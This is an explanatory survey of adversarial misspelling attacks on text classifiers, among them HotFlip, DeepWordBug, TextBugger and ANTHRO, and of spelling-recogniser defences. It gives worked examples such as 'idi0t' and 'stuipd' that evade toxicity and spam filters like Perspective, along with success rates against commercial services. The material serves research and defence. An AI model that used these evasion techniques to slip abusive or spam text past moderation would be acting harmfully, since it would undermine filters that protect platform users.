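# Adversarial typos and look-alike characters: attacks on text classifiers and defences against them

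## How text classifiers read words, and how an attack on them is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, abusive or acceptable, or favourable or unfavourable for a film review. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn from many labelled examples how wording relates to labels. They can be very accurate on clean text and still mislabel text because of a typo that a reader would barely notice. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a review that calls a film "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". The classifier labelled it positive, but switched to negative when two neighbouring letters were swapped to turn "beautiful" into "beuatiful".

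An adversarial typo is a misspelling chosen because it changes a classifier's answer. Spammers have long misspelt words to get past email filters while keeping the message legible, and Pruthi and colleagues add that people under automated internet censorship do the same when they write to each other. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) mentions hate-speech detectors among the systems that chosen typos have fooled; a commenter who types "idoit" for "idiot" is relying on the same weakness. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that most misspellings are accidents. People mistype search queries and chatbot prompts, and scanning software confuses "rn" with "m". An attacker, however, can try many misspellings and keep the one that works, so a classifier that handles ordinary typing errors well may still fail on chosen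 ones.

### What reaches the classifier

A neural network computes with numbers, so software called a tokeniser first cuts the text into units and looks each one up in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each entry has its own vector, a row of learned numbers, and the network works only with these vectors. The units come in four sizes.

A word-level system has one vocabulary entry per word, and a character-level system has one per letter or sign. A byte-level system uses the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, where a plain English letter takes one byte and most other characters take several. Subword tokens fall between words and characters. They are used by BERT, the 2018 Google language model that much of the research on adversarial typos is based on. The usual way to build a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the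 pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. BERT's own method, WordPiece, chooses its merges by a slightly different criterion. Common words end up as single units, while rare ones are split into several pieces.

| Unit | "beautiful" | "beuatiful" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | beautiful | unknown |
| Character | b e a u t i f u l | b e u a t i f u l |
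| Subword | beautiful | be + ua + ti + ful |
| Byte | 98 101 97 117 116 105 102 117 108 | 98 101 117 97 116 105 102 117 108 |

The subword split in the table is only an illustration, since every tokeniser cuts according to its own list.

A word-level system maps every word missing from its word list (an out-of-vocabulary word) to one shared entry, "unknown". The classifier therefore receives the same input for "beuatiful", "beautful" and "beauttiful", while the rest of the sentence is unchanged. An attacker can do little more than hide a word from the classifier, unless the typo spells another listed word, as when "salt" becomes "slat".

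A subword system almost never has to label a word "unknown". It splits the word into pieces, whose vectors were learned from other words that contain them. Pieces such as "ua" and "ti" have no particular connection to beauty. Some typos avoid this problem because they are so common. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, note that a tokeniser built from web text may well include "teh" as a single unit. Less common typos disrupt the token sequence heavily. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared token sequences before and after random damage and found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting an entire word altered only 1.0 to 1.7.

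The evidence is divided on whether models that read smaller units are safer because they still receive most of a misspelled word's letters unchanged. Tao and colleagues gave a character-level model and three subword models the same further training, then replaced characters at random with a probability of 10%. On a sentence-similarity task, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean score and the subword models kept 49 to 55%. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenisers, and the byte-level model was one of the two most robust to realistic changes to the text. But in the 2019 experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, where an attacker chose the typos, the character and subword classifiers lost more accuracy than the word-level one. Their explanation is that every different typo gives such a model a different input, so the attacker has more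 chances to find one that the model misclassifies.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two newer papers measured damage not aimed at any particular model, while the 2019 paper measured the most harmful typo a search could find. The 2019 character-level model was also a small network trained only on film reviews, so it is a poor guide to how a large pretrained character-level model would perform under attack.

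### What the attacker may change

A perturbation is a changed version of an input that a person should still read as the original. The attack surface B(x) is the set of all perturbations an attacker may use on an input x. A claim that a classifier is robust is not well defined unless it specifies B(x).

Most attack surfaces for typos are defined by edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Beautiful" and "beautful" are at distance 1, because only the "i" is deleted. "Beautiful" and "beutifull" are at distance 2, because the "a" is deleted and an "l" is added. Under this definition, known as Levenshtein distance, "beuatiful" is also at distance 2 from "beautiful", because two letters are substituted. Many papers on typos count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit, which puts "beuatiful" at distance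 1.

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one such edit, swaps included, in every word of the sentence, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Inserting a letter into one of the two gaps in "the" gives 51 different results (52, less one duplicate, because doubling the "h" gives the same string from either gap). One deletion, 25 substitutions for the "h" and the unchanged word bring the total to 78 forms. "Was" also has 78, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. The attacker chooses a form for each word independently, so "the movie was miserable" has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 allowed versions, as Jones and colleagues report. The film reviews in their tests had about 10<sup>97</sup> versions on average. Under Pruthi and colleagues' narrower rule, which allows edits to at most two words per sentence, the average was about 5 million.

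Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in each input value would affect the model's output. A black-box attacker has only the outputs, and may be limited to few queries or none. This knowledge affects how quickly an attacker finds a damaging typo, but not whether B(x) contains one.

### Why the first and last letters stay fixed

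An attack's score is meaningful only if the perturbed text still reads as the original. Spam that nobody can decipher is useless to the spammer, and a classifier that fails on gibberish has not made a mistake that a person would avoid. Researchers cannot show people 431 million versions of a sentence, so they use a rule to judge readability instead. Pruthi's group and Jones's group both forbid changes to a word's first and last letters, and both cite the same two sources for this rule.

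In his unpublished doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Rawlinson (1976) shuffled letters inside words, for instance leaving the first two and last two in place, and tested adults and children. He concluded that readers identify middle letters largely without regard to their position, and that larger units matter only at the beginnings and ends of words. He called these conclusions open to question.

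The other source for the rule is a web page that the psychologist Matt Davis wrote for the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. Much of it corrects the rule's simplest form, a claim in an email then going round the internet that the order of letters does not matter as long as the first and last are right. Davis calls this claim "clearly wrong". One of his counterexamples is "magltheuansr", which keeps the first and last letters of "manslaughter" but is very hard to read. He explains that jumbled text is easier to read when letters move only one place, when the result is not another real word, and when the sentence is predictable.

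An experiment on reading speed gives better support. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), thirty students read eighty sentences in which about 40% of the words contained swapped letters. They read normal text at 255 words a minute, but slowed to 227 when the swaps were inside words, 189 when they were at the ends and 163 when they were at the beginnings. This is a good reason to protect the outer letters, especially the first, although half the students said they had not understood a few words.

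The same paper gives a reason for caution about attacks that replace letters. Rayner and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading time tripled when dissimilar letters were substituted inside a word ("prkylem" for "problem"), and comprehension suffered too. *The 'Cambridge email'*, a later page from the same Cambridge unit, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, also states that changing the order of letters does much less harm than changing the letters. Yet the attack surface of Jones's group allows any internal letter to become any other. The comparison is not exact, because "prkylem" has two wrong letters and their attacker may change only one per word. Still, the reading research supports the use of swaps much more strongly than the use of substitutions, and the 2006 experiment did not test added or missing letters.

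Typos can slow readers down without making them misread a text, so the test for an attack on a classifier is whether people would still give the text its original label. In a human study by Pruthi and colleagues, readers gave the original sentiment label to 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, and to 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. This suggests that altering a character or two per review rarely changes the label people give it. The study is weaker evidence about sentences with a typo in every word, such as "thae mvie wis misreable", which the larger attack surface permits.

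### Four ways to count correct answers

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 sentences correctly as written, so its standard accuracy is 90%. An attack program then searches for a damaging perturbation of each sentence, and 60 sentences still get the right label, so the attack accuracy is 60%. If someone could test every perturbation in B(x), only 45 sentences would keep the right label under all of them, so the robust accuracy is 45%. A mathematical method proves for 35 sentences that no allowed perturbation changes the label, so the certified accuracy is 35%.

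Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes. Here the attack changed 30 of 90, or 33%. A perfect search would have changed 45, or 50%. The success rate is a share of the 90 correct predictions, not of all 100 sentences, so converting it to an attack accuracy requires the standard accuracy.

The four figures always stand in the same order:

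certified ≤ robust ≤ attack ≤ standard

The reason is easiest to follow from the definition of robust accuracy that Jones and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and x̃ a perturbed version of x. The bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its minimum over B(x) is 1 only if f classifies every version correctly, and 𝔼 is the average over sentences. Standard accuracy covers one member of B(x), the original sentence. Accuracy under attack also covers the versions the attack tries, and robust accuracy covers all of B(x). Each measure includes every version covered by the one before, so the score can only fall or stay level. (This assumes the usual convention that a sentence already wrong before the attack counts as wrong after it.) Certified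 accuracy is lowest because it counts only sentences that are proven safe, and a sentence can be safe without a proof. In the example, ten sentences are safe but the method has failed to prove it.

The gap at the other end causes more trouble. Fifteen of the 60 sentences that survived the attack have a damaging typo that the search never tried. The number it misses depends on how many typos it tries, and searches often try only a small share of them. When Jones and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers in 2020, their program tried only deletions in the longer words, which covers 7 of the 389 possible typos of "miserable". They describe this as a very limited attack. Pruthi and colleagues could try every possible one-character edit in a sentence, so their attack accuracy equals the robust accuracy when only one edit is allowed. For two edits, they kept the most promising first edit and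 then searched for a second, so the attack accuracy was again only an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

A defence tested only by a search can therefore look better than it is. Suppose a defence hides the confidence scores that guide the search. The search now gives up earlier and leaves 80 sentences correctly classified instead of 60, although robust accuracy is still 45%. The apparent gain of 20 points will disappear under a better search. Certified accuracy errs in the other direction, because a weak proof method lowers it without making any sentence less safe. A comparison between different measures is therefore valid when one system's robust or certified accuracy is higher than another's attack accuracy on the same sentences and the same attack surface. The first system is then more robust, because attack accuracy can only overstate the second's robustness.

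## Typos chosen to change a classifier's answer

Early attacks were done by hand. Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw, gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 100%. In 2017 the New York Times was planning to use it to flag abusive comments for its moderators. In February of that year, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine sample phrases from the service's website and misspelt the abusive words (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, but 17% when "stupid" was spelt "stuipd". A sentence ending in "you're an idiot" fell from 84% to 20% with "idiiot", and adding a full stop to make "st.upid" lowered another phrase's score from 86% to 2%.

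Hosseini and colleagues saw only the scores, so this was a black-box attack. They noticed that a misspelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. Random changes to toxic words were less reliable, and they call the service "somewhat robust" to these. They list only nine phrases and give no record of failed attempts, so we can't tell from their results how often a typo succeeds, only that an attacker who keeps trying can find one that does. By the end of 2018, three research groups had written programs to automate this search.

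### HotFlip: estimating the best change from gradients

A 200-character news summary written in a 70-character alphabet has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character substitutions. Testing them all means running the classifier 13,800 times, then starting again for a second substitution. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of every substitution from a single run. The attack is white-box because it needs the model's parameters.

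A character-level classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character. Replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 from one place to another. The program first runs the classifier forwards to obtain the loss J, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. It then runs the calculation backwards to obtain the gradients, which indicate how fast J would rise if each entry in each list increased. The estimated effect of changing character a to character b at position i is the difference between two of these gradients:

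$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the gradient is 1.9 for "P" and 0.3 for "d", changing "d" to "P" should raise the loss by about 1.6. The program calculates this difference for every character at every position and picks the change with the largest one.

The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a character is not a small change. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradients after each change. It also uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. HotFlip can also insert or delete a character, which it treats as a series of substitutions because every later letter in the word moves by one place.

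Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network that sorts news stories from the AG's News collection into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of a story's characters, but it could not turn a word into another word on the word list. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. The attack's success rate was 98.16%. In a run that also allowed insertions and deletions, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. The changes affected people far less, lowering their median accuracy at naming the topic from 87.49% to 85.71%.

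The researchers also checked which words' internal vectors in the network were closest to those of misspelt words. "Loral", a typo for "local", was closest to "moral", and "taln", a typo for "talk", was closest to "tall" and "tale". This fits the finding of Pruthi and colleagues that character-level models give an attacker more options.

### DeepWordBug: ranking the words first

Someone attacking a commercial filter can't see its gradients. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) instead ranks words using only the classifier's scores. Its program, DeepWordBug, replaces one word at a time with the "unknown" symbol and records how far the score drops. Suppose a filter gives the invented comment "only an idiot would enjoy this film" a score of 0.91 for abuse, and labels anything above 0.50 abusive.

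| Hidden word | Score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| only | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| an | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| idiot | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| would | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| enjoy | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| this | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.03 |

An attacker can find that "idiot" is the word to misspell with eight queries, one for the full comment and one for each word. If the filter works at word level, any misspelling missing from its word list will lower the score to exactly 0.22, so the attacker can use any of them. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the type of edit made little difference against their word-level network.

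DeepWordBug can also rank words using scores suited to networks that read from left to right. One score compares the classifier's output just before and just after it reads a word. Another, the temporal tail score, compares the classifier's output on the rest of the text with and without the word at its start. After ranking the words, DeepWordBug edits the top one by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. It then moves down the list until it reaches a fixed number of edits.

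Gao and colleagues ran the attack on eight collections of news, reviews, questions and email, with a limit of 30 edits per text. They report that accuracy fell by an average of 68% for a word-level network and 48% for a character-level one. These percentages are relative to the original accuracy, so the word-level network's drop from 95.5% to 42.6% on Amazon reviews counts as 55%. Misspelling randomly chosen words in the same reviews left accuracy at 93.9%. On spam detection, misspelling the top-ranked words cut accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%, while misspelling random words cut it to 67.8%.

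Thirty edits is a generous limit. The average news item in these tests has about 41 words, so the attacker could misspell nearly three quarters of them. The program can also change first and last letters. One altered email contains the words "east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage", which probably few people could read easily. Gao and colleagues believed that most readers would understand their altered texts, but they did not measure this.

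In the spam test, the attack was better at making legitimate email look like spam than at making spam look legitimate, which is what spammers want. In the training emails, 70% of the "unknown" symbols occurred in spam, so the network had learned to treat unfamiliar words as a sign of spam. Even so, it classified a message offering cheap loans as legitimate once the message contained "nwes" and "thuosands".

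Ranking words one at a time can underrate words that support the same label. In "an awful, terrible film", hiding either adjective may barely change the score, because the other still marks the review as negative. Both adjectives then rank low, even though misspelling them together might change the label.

### TextBugger: testing several edits on commercial services

When a classifier reads subword tokens or characters, different misspellings of the same word can get very different scores. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, therefore test several versions of each important word. The black-box form of their program works in four steps:

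1. It scores each sentence on its own, discards those that do not get the text's overall label, and starts with the sentence the classifier is most confident about.
2. It ranks the words in that sentence by deleting each in turn.
3. For the top word it makes five candidates: one with a space inserted, one with an inner letter deleted, one with two inner letters swapped, one with a character replaced by a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard, and one that replaces the whole word with a related word.
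4. It keeps the candidate that lowers the score most, then moves to the next word until the label changes.

In the invented comment, the candidates to replace "idiot" might score 0.47 ("id iot"), 0.63 ("idot"), 0.58 ("idoit"), 0.39 ("idi0t") and 0.85 ("fool"). The program would choose "idi0t", and the comment would pass the filter.

Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment systems and five toxicity systems, most of them commercial services, and ran DeepWordBug on the same texts for comparison. DeepWordBug altered 10% of the words in every case.

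| Service and texts | TextBugger success rate | Words changed by TextBugger | DeepWordBug success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend, film reviews | 100% | 1.2% | 68.1% |
| Microsoft Azure, film reviews | 100% | 5.7% | 56.3% |
| Google Cloud, film reviews | 70.1% | 1.9% | 43.6% |
| Google Perspective, comments | 60.1% | 5.6% | 33.5% |

The reviews averaged 216 words, so the attack on Amazon's service changed fewer than three words in a typical review. Texts that Li and colleagues had prepared against a simple classifier of their own also fooled Perspective 38.1% of the time, so an attacker could sometimes succeed without querying the target service.

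One of the five edits replaces a whole word, so these results are not purely about typos, although the program used that edit less than most of the others. Li and colleagues also checked the altered texts with readers, which Gao's group had not done. They had 297 people on a crowdsourcing site label original and altered texts, and these readers gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. The companies told the researchers they would fix the problems, so the table describes the services as they were in 2018.

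### Random noise and chosen typos

Li and colleagues also misspelt 10% of the words at random, which changed at most 2.7% of the correct predictions of three classifiers they had trained themselves, while TextBugger changed between 80% and 95%. Random typos are also poor training data. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added HotFlip's substitutions to the training texts, the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. Adding substitutions made without gradients lowered it only to 95.63%.

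Random typos can also do harm. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added errors to French, German and Czech versions of talks, without searching for harmful ones, and ran the text through systems that translate into English. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. A French system that scored 42.5 on clean text scored 10.5 after one letter swap in every word of four letters or more, and 8.3 after one keyboard slip in every word. With the same two kinds of error, a German system built on subword tokens fell from 34.2 to 3.4 and 0.6 respectively.

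Two differences probably explain why typos harmed translation so much more than classification. Belinkov and Bisk altered almost every word, whereas the random tests on classifiers altered about one in ten. A translation also depends on nearly every word in the sentence, while a film review usually contains several words that point to the same label. Random typos must be spread throughout a text to do as much damage to a classifier as an attacker can do by finding and altering those few words.

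Belinkov and Bisk also tested mistakes that people had made, collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. A program inserted these errors into correct sentences, so Sperduti and Moreo class them as "hybrid". The French system scored 17.4 on this text. Training on scrambled words and keyboard slips raised the score to only 18.7, while training on human errors raised it to 36.0. In a sample of about forty German errors, a third reflected how the word sounds and another third were omitted letters, and the artificial noise contained neither kind.

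The later paper *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported better results with a different mixture of artificial errors. Training on this mixture recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to human errors, although it made no significant difference on another test set. Artificial typos can evidently stand in for human ones to some extent, depending on the mixture used.

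### The misspellings people write on purpose

People trying to slip an insult past a filter misspell words on purpose, whereas human errors in essays are accidents. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out to collect these deliberate misspellings. They extracted over 600,000 variant spellings from more than 18 million sentences in nine collections, chosen because they contained hate speech and other offensive text. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words by a code for how they sound, treating "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". It then keeps the spellings within a small edit distance of the target word.

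Besides making accidental typos, people repeat letters ("diiirty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), put capitals inside a word to make a point, and swap in letters that sound the same ("republikan"). Hosseini's "idiiot" looks like something a commenter might type, but many of the misspellings produced by programs do not. Le and colleagues found this when they generated misspellings of offensive words and searched for them in real comments.

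| Source of the misspellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

The Reddit column covers only five words and counts a spelling if at least 50 people had used it. The news column covers more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments. ANTHRO was bound to do well because it only offers spellings that somebody has already written. The DeepWordBug row is misleading because Le and colleagues describe that program as substituting accented or look-alike characters, but the 2018 paper used ordinary letter edits. The row therefore does not show how common those edits are. TextBugger's figures are more informative. About half of its misspellings of very common insults are in real use, but few of its misspellings of rarer words are.

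Restricting the attacker to human spellings did not make the attack much weaker. Le and colleagues' attack, ANTHRO, combined their collection of these spellings with TextBugger's word ranking. They tested it on detectors of toxic comments, hate speech and bullying. Against a version of BERT that ignores capitals, ANTHRO's success rate was between 71% and 82%, and TextBugger's between 76% and 94%. Against RoBERTa, a related model that distinguishes capitals, ANTHRO did better than TextBugger on all three tasks, with success rates of 78% to 93% compared with 72% to 87%. Human raters judged ANTHRO's texts over 50% better at preserving the meaning and 40% better at passing as human writing.

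This partly answers the objection that attack programs produce text nobody would write. The individual spellings are real, and they fool classifiers about as often as invented ones. However, a program still uses the classifier's scores to choose which word to alter and which spelling to use. The results therefore do not show how often ordinary users get past a filter, since most users make a few attempts at most.

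### Results from 2026

There are few recent results on attacks against ordinary classifiers. Sperduti and Moreo observe that the number of papers on misspellings has dropped since large language models arrived. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) states that Perspective had not significantly improved since Hosseini and colleagues published their attack. But that paper studies how Perspective handles negation, such as scoring "not stupid" almost as high as "stupid", so it is weak evidence about typos.

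In the most detailed recent study, *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five BERT-family models to label Arabic tweets as positive or negative, then attacked them with three kinds of character change. They added diacritics, the small vowel marks that everyday Arabic writing mostly omits. They replaced letters with similar-looking ones, which in Arabic may differ by a single dot. They also respelt words to match the pronunciation of other dialects. None of these attacks involved ranking words by importance. The table gives accuracy before and after each attack.

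| Model | Clean text | Diacritics | Similar letters | Dialect spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |

A fall from 94% to 2% is as bad as any in the English studies, but the diacritics result is easy to explain and prevent. The original tweets contained no diacritics, so the models had seen none while learning the task. Deleting all diacritics before classification would restore every one of these tweets exactly, but it would not reverse the substitution of similar letters, which are ordinary letters of the alphabet. Some altered tweets may also not have kept their meaning, because diacritics can turn one Arabic word into another, and Alajmi and colleagues relied on automatic similarity scores to check for this.

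The differences between models are harder to dismiss. All five had the same training for the task, yet MARBERT lost at most 13 points of accuracy and AraBERT lost all of it. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT benefited from its earlier training on a large, untidy collection of tweets in several dialects and sometimes in mixed scripts. If they are right, earlier training can protect a model more than later training on the attacks. Training AraBERT on altered tweets raised its accuracy under the diacritics attack only to 22.6%.

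## Correcting the spelling before classifying

A developer can try to correct typos before the text reaches the classifier, instead of training the classifier to cope with them. Li and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a Microsoft spelling checker that takes the surrounding words into account. It cut the success rate of their attack on Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of the edits that replaced a whole word with a related one, because such edits leave no misspelling to correct.

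Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector specifically as a defence. Their word recogniser is a separate network that takes a possibly misspelt sentence, predicts the intended words and passes them to the classifier. Because the two networks are trained separately, one recogniser can serve several classifiers and can learn from unlabelled text.

### The semi-character network

The recogniser extends the semi-character network, which Sakaguchi and colleagues published in 2017. This network represents each word as three blocks of 66 numbers, with one number in each block for every character in the system's character set. One block marks the word's first letter and another marks its last. The third counts how many times each character appears in between, regardless of order.

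For "beautiful", the outer blocks mark the first and last letters, "b" and "l", and the middle block counts the letters between them, which are one each of a, e, f, i and t, and two of u. "Beuatiful" produces exactly the same 198 numbers, so the network can't distinguish the typo from the correct word. Deleting the "i" changes one number, and replacing it with another letter changes two.

Some real words also share a code. "Salt" and "slat" both start with "s", end with "t" and have an "a" and an "l" in between. To tell such words apart, the network has to use the rest of the sentence, which it reads forwards and backwards before predicting a word for each position. To train it, Pruthi and colleagues put random typos into film reviews and had the network restore the original words.

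### Three ways to handle an unknown word

The main recogniser can output only 10,000 words, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in its training reviews. It often labels such words "unknown", and something must then go to the classifier in their place. Suppose "turgid" is missing from the list and an attacker misspells it. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks:

- **Pass-through** sends the word on as typed. BERT then receives "turgd", "tugid" or "turrgid", each split into different subword tokens.
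- **The neutral word** replaces every unknown word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. All the typos of "turgid" that the recogniser fails to identify now look the same to BERT.
- **The background model** hands the word to another recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. It may restore "turgid" from most of the typos, but it might turn one of them into "torrid".

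The neutral word has an obvious cost, because it also removes correctly spelt words that the recogniser doesn't know.

### What the recogniser saved

The attacker in these tests may swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker may not change a word's first or last letter, or edit words of fewer than four letters or very common words such as "the". The program tries every possible one-letter edit and swap. For a two-edit attack, it keeps the edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence and then edits another word. When the classifier is used with a recogniser, a typo must get past the two combined.

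The table gives BERT's accuracy at labelling film reviews positive or negative when the attacker may use all four kinds of edit.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Data augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline (spelling checker) | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
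| Recogniser, background model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Two edits per review reduce undefended BERT's accuracy to far below the 50% expected from random guessing. In the human study, readers still gave nearly all the altered reviews their original label.

Training the classifier itself on typos barely helped. When Pruthi and colleagues used data augmentation, doubling the training set with randomly misspelt reviews, BERT became easier to fool. They also tried adversarial training, repeatedly adding typos that had fooled the current version of the classifier until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points against one edit but fell by 4.4 against two. The retrained classifiers made few errors on their training examples but did not generalise to typos in new words. A recogniser has an easier task because it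 is trained on the correct word for each typo rather than on sentiment labels.

The protection varied a lot with the kind of edit. With the neutral-word recogniser, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% whether the attacker made no swaps, one or two, because swaps inside a word don't change the recogniser's input. One insertion lowered accuracy to 78.0%, compared with 46.2% for undefended BERT.

Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test on 200 pairs of sentences, where BERT had to decide whether the two sentences meant the same thing.

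| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| After the Deadline | 89.9% | 75.8% | 61.6% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Here the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text by five points, because it replaced some correctly spelt names. Names matter more when comparing two sentences than when judging whether a review is favourable. After two edits, the neutral word scored one point higher than pass-through, a difference of two sentence pairs out of 200. After one edit, it scored lower. Pass-through is the better choice for this task unless nearly all the input is under attack.

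Both tables cover attackers who alter at most two words. Jones and colleagues later let the attacker put a typo in every word, and measured an average accuracy of only 35.3% for a classifier that used this kind of corrector.

### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the safest

The background model restored words with the fewest mistakes. When Pruthi and colleagues put a typo in every eligible word of the test reviews, 6.9% of the background model's output words were wrong, compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word version. But BERT was more accurate under attack with the neutral-word version.

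The same explanation also shows why some classifiers without a recogniser are more vulnerable than others. One edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points and the character-level network's by 37.7, but it lowered the word-level network's by only 20.6, because most typos of a word reach that network as the same "unknown" symbol.

A recogniser can restrict the attacker's options in the same way, by turning many typos into few outputs. Pruthi and colleagues call the relevant quantity sensitivity, the share of an attacker's different typos that reach the classifier as different inputs:

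$$S=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\ldots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Here s is a sentence and s′₁ to s′ₙ are its n misspelt versions. W is the recogniser, and V converts the recogniser's output into the form the classifier reads, such as subword tokens. The symbol #ᵤ counts the distinct results, and 𝔼 averages over sentences. If 100 typos of a word produce 12 different inputs to the classifier, the sensitivity for that word is 12%.

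Pruthi and colleagues measured sensitivity by picking one word at random in each sentence and misspelling it in every allowed way. Sensitivity depends on the classifier as well as the recogniser, so the table gives separate figures for BERT and the word-level network.

| Fallback | Words restored wrongly | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy after one edit, BERT | Sensitivity, word-level | Accuracy after one edit, word-level |
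|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |

For BERT, accuracy under attack rises as sensitivity falls. The background model and the neutral word differ by only two points, though, and by half a point after two edits. Pruthi and colleagues give no margins of error, so the BERT results alone would be weak evidence.

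The results for the word-level network are stronger evidence. Pass-through and the neutral word tie on sensitivity and accuracy, as expected, because a word-level network treats all unlisted words alike. The background model restores more words than either, but it protects the network least. Its wrong corrections can be real words with misleading meanings, which may do more harm than missing words.

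Sensitivity is useful for comparing recognisers under the same attack, but not for comparing attacks. "Beautiful" has six possible internal swaps, so even a recogniser that gives the same output for all of them has a sensitivity of 17%. The word has about 200 possible insertions, so a recogniser that gives two different outputs for them has a sensitivity of 1%. In the tests, insertions had the lowest sensitivity of the four kinds of edit and still did the most damage to BERT.

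A recogniser can have low sensitivity and still be useless. If it replaced every word with "a", an attacker would have no way to vary its output, but the classifier would have no information to work with. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend combining low sensitivity with a low error rate, though they found that improving one often worsened the other.

### Correctors that make more use of the sentence

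Later researchers worked mainly on reducing errors. *NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) compares ten spelling correctors. Some typos are ambiguous without context. For example, "thaught" means "taught" in "Who thaught you calculus?" but "thought" in "I never thaught I would be awarded the fellowship". On 322 sentences with such errors, a corrector that ignores context can get at most half right. The semi-character network corrected 65.9% of them, and a corrector based on BERT corrected 72.1%.

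The kind of typos used in training mattered even more. The semi-character network corrected 64.2% of language learners' misspellings when trained on random edits, and 76.0% when trained on errors modelled on the ones people make.

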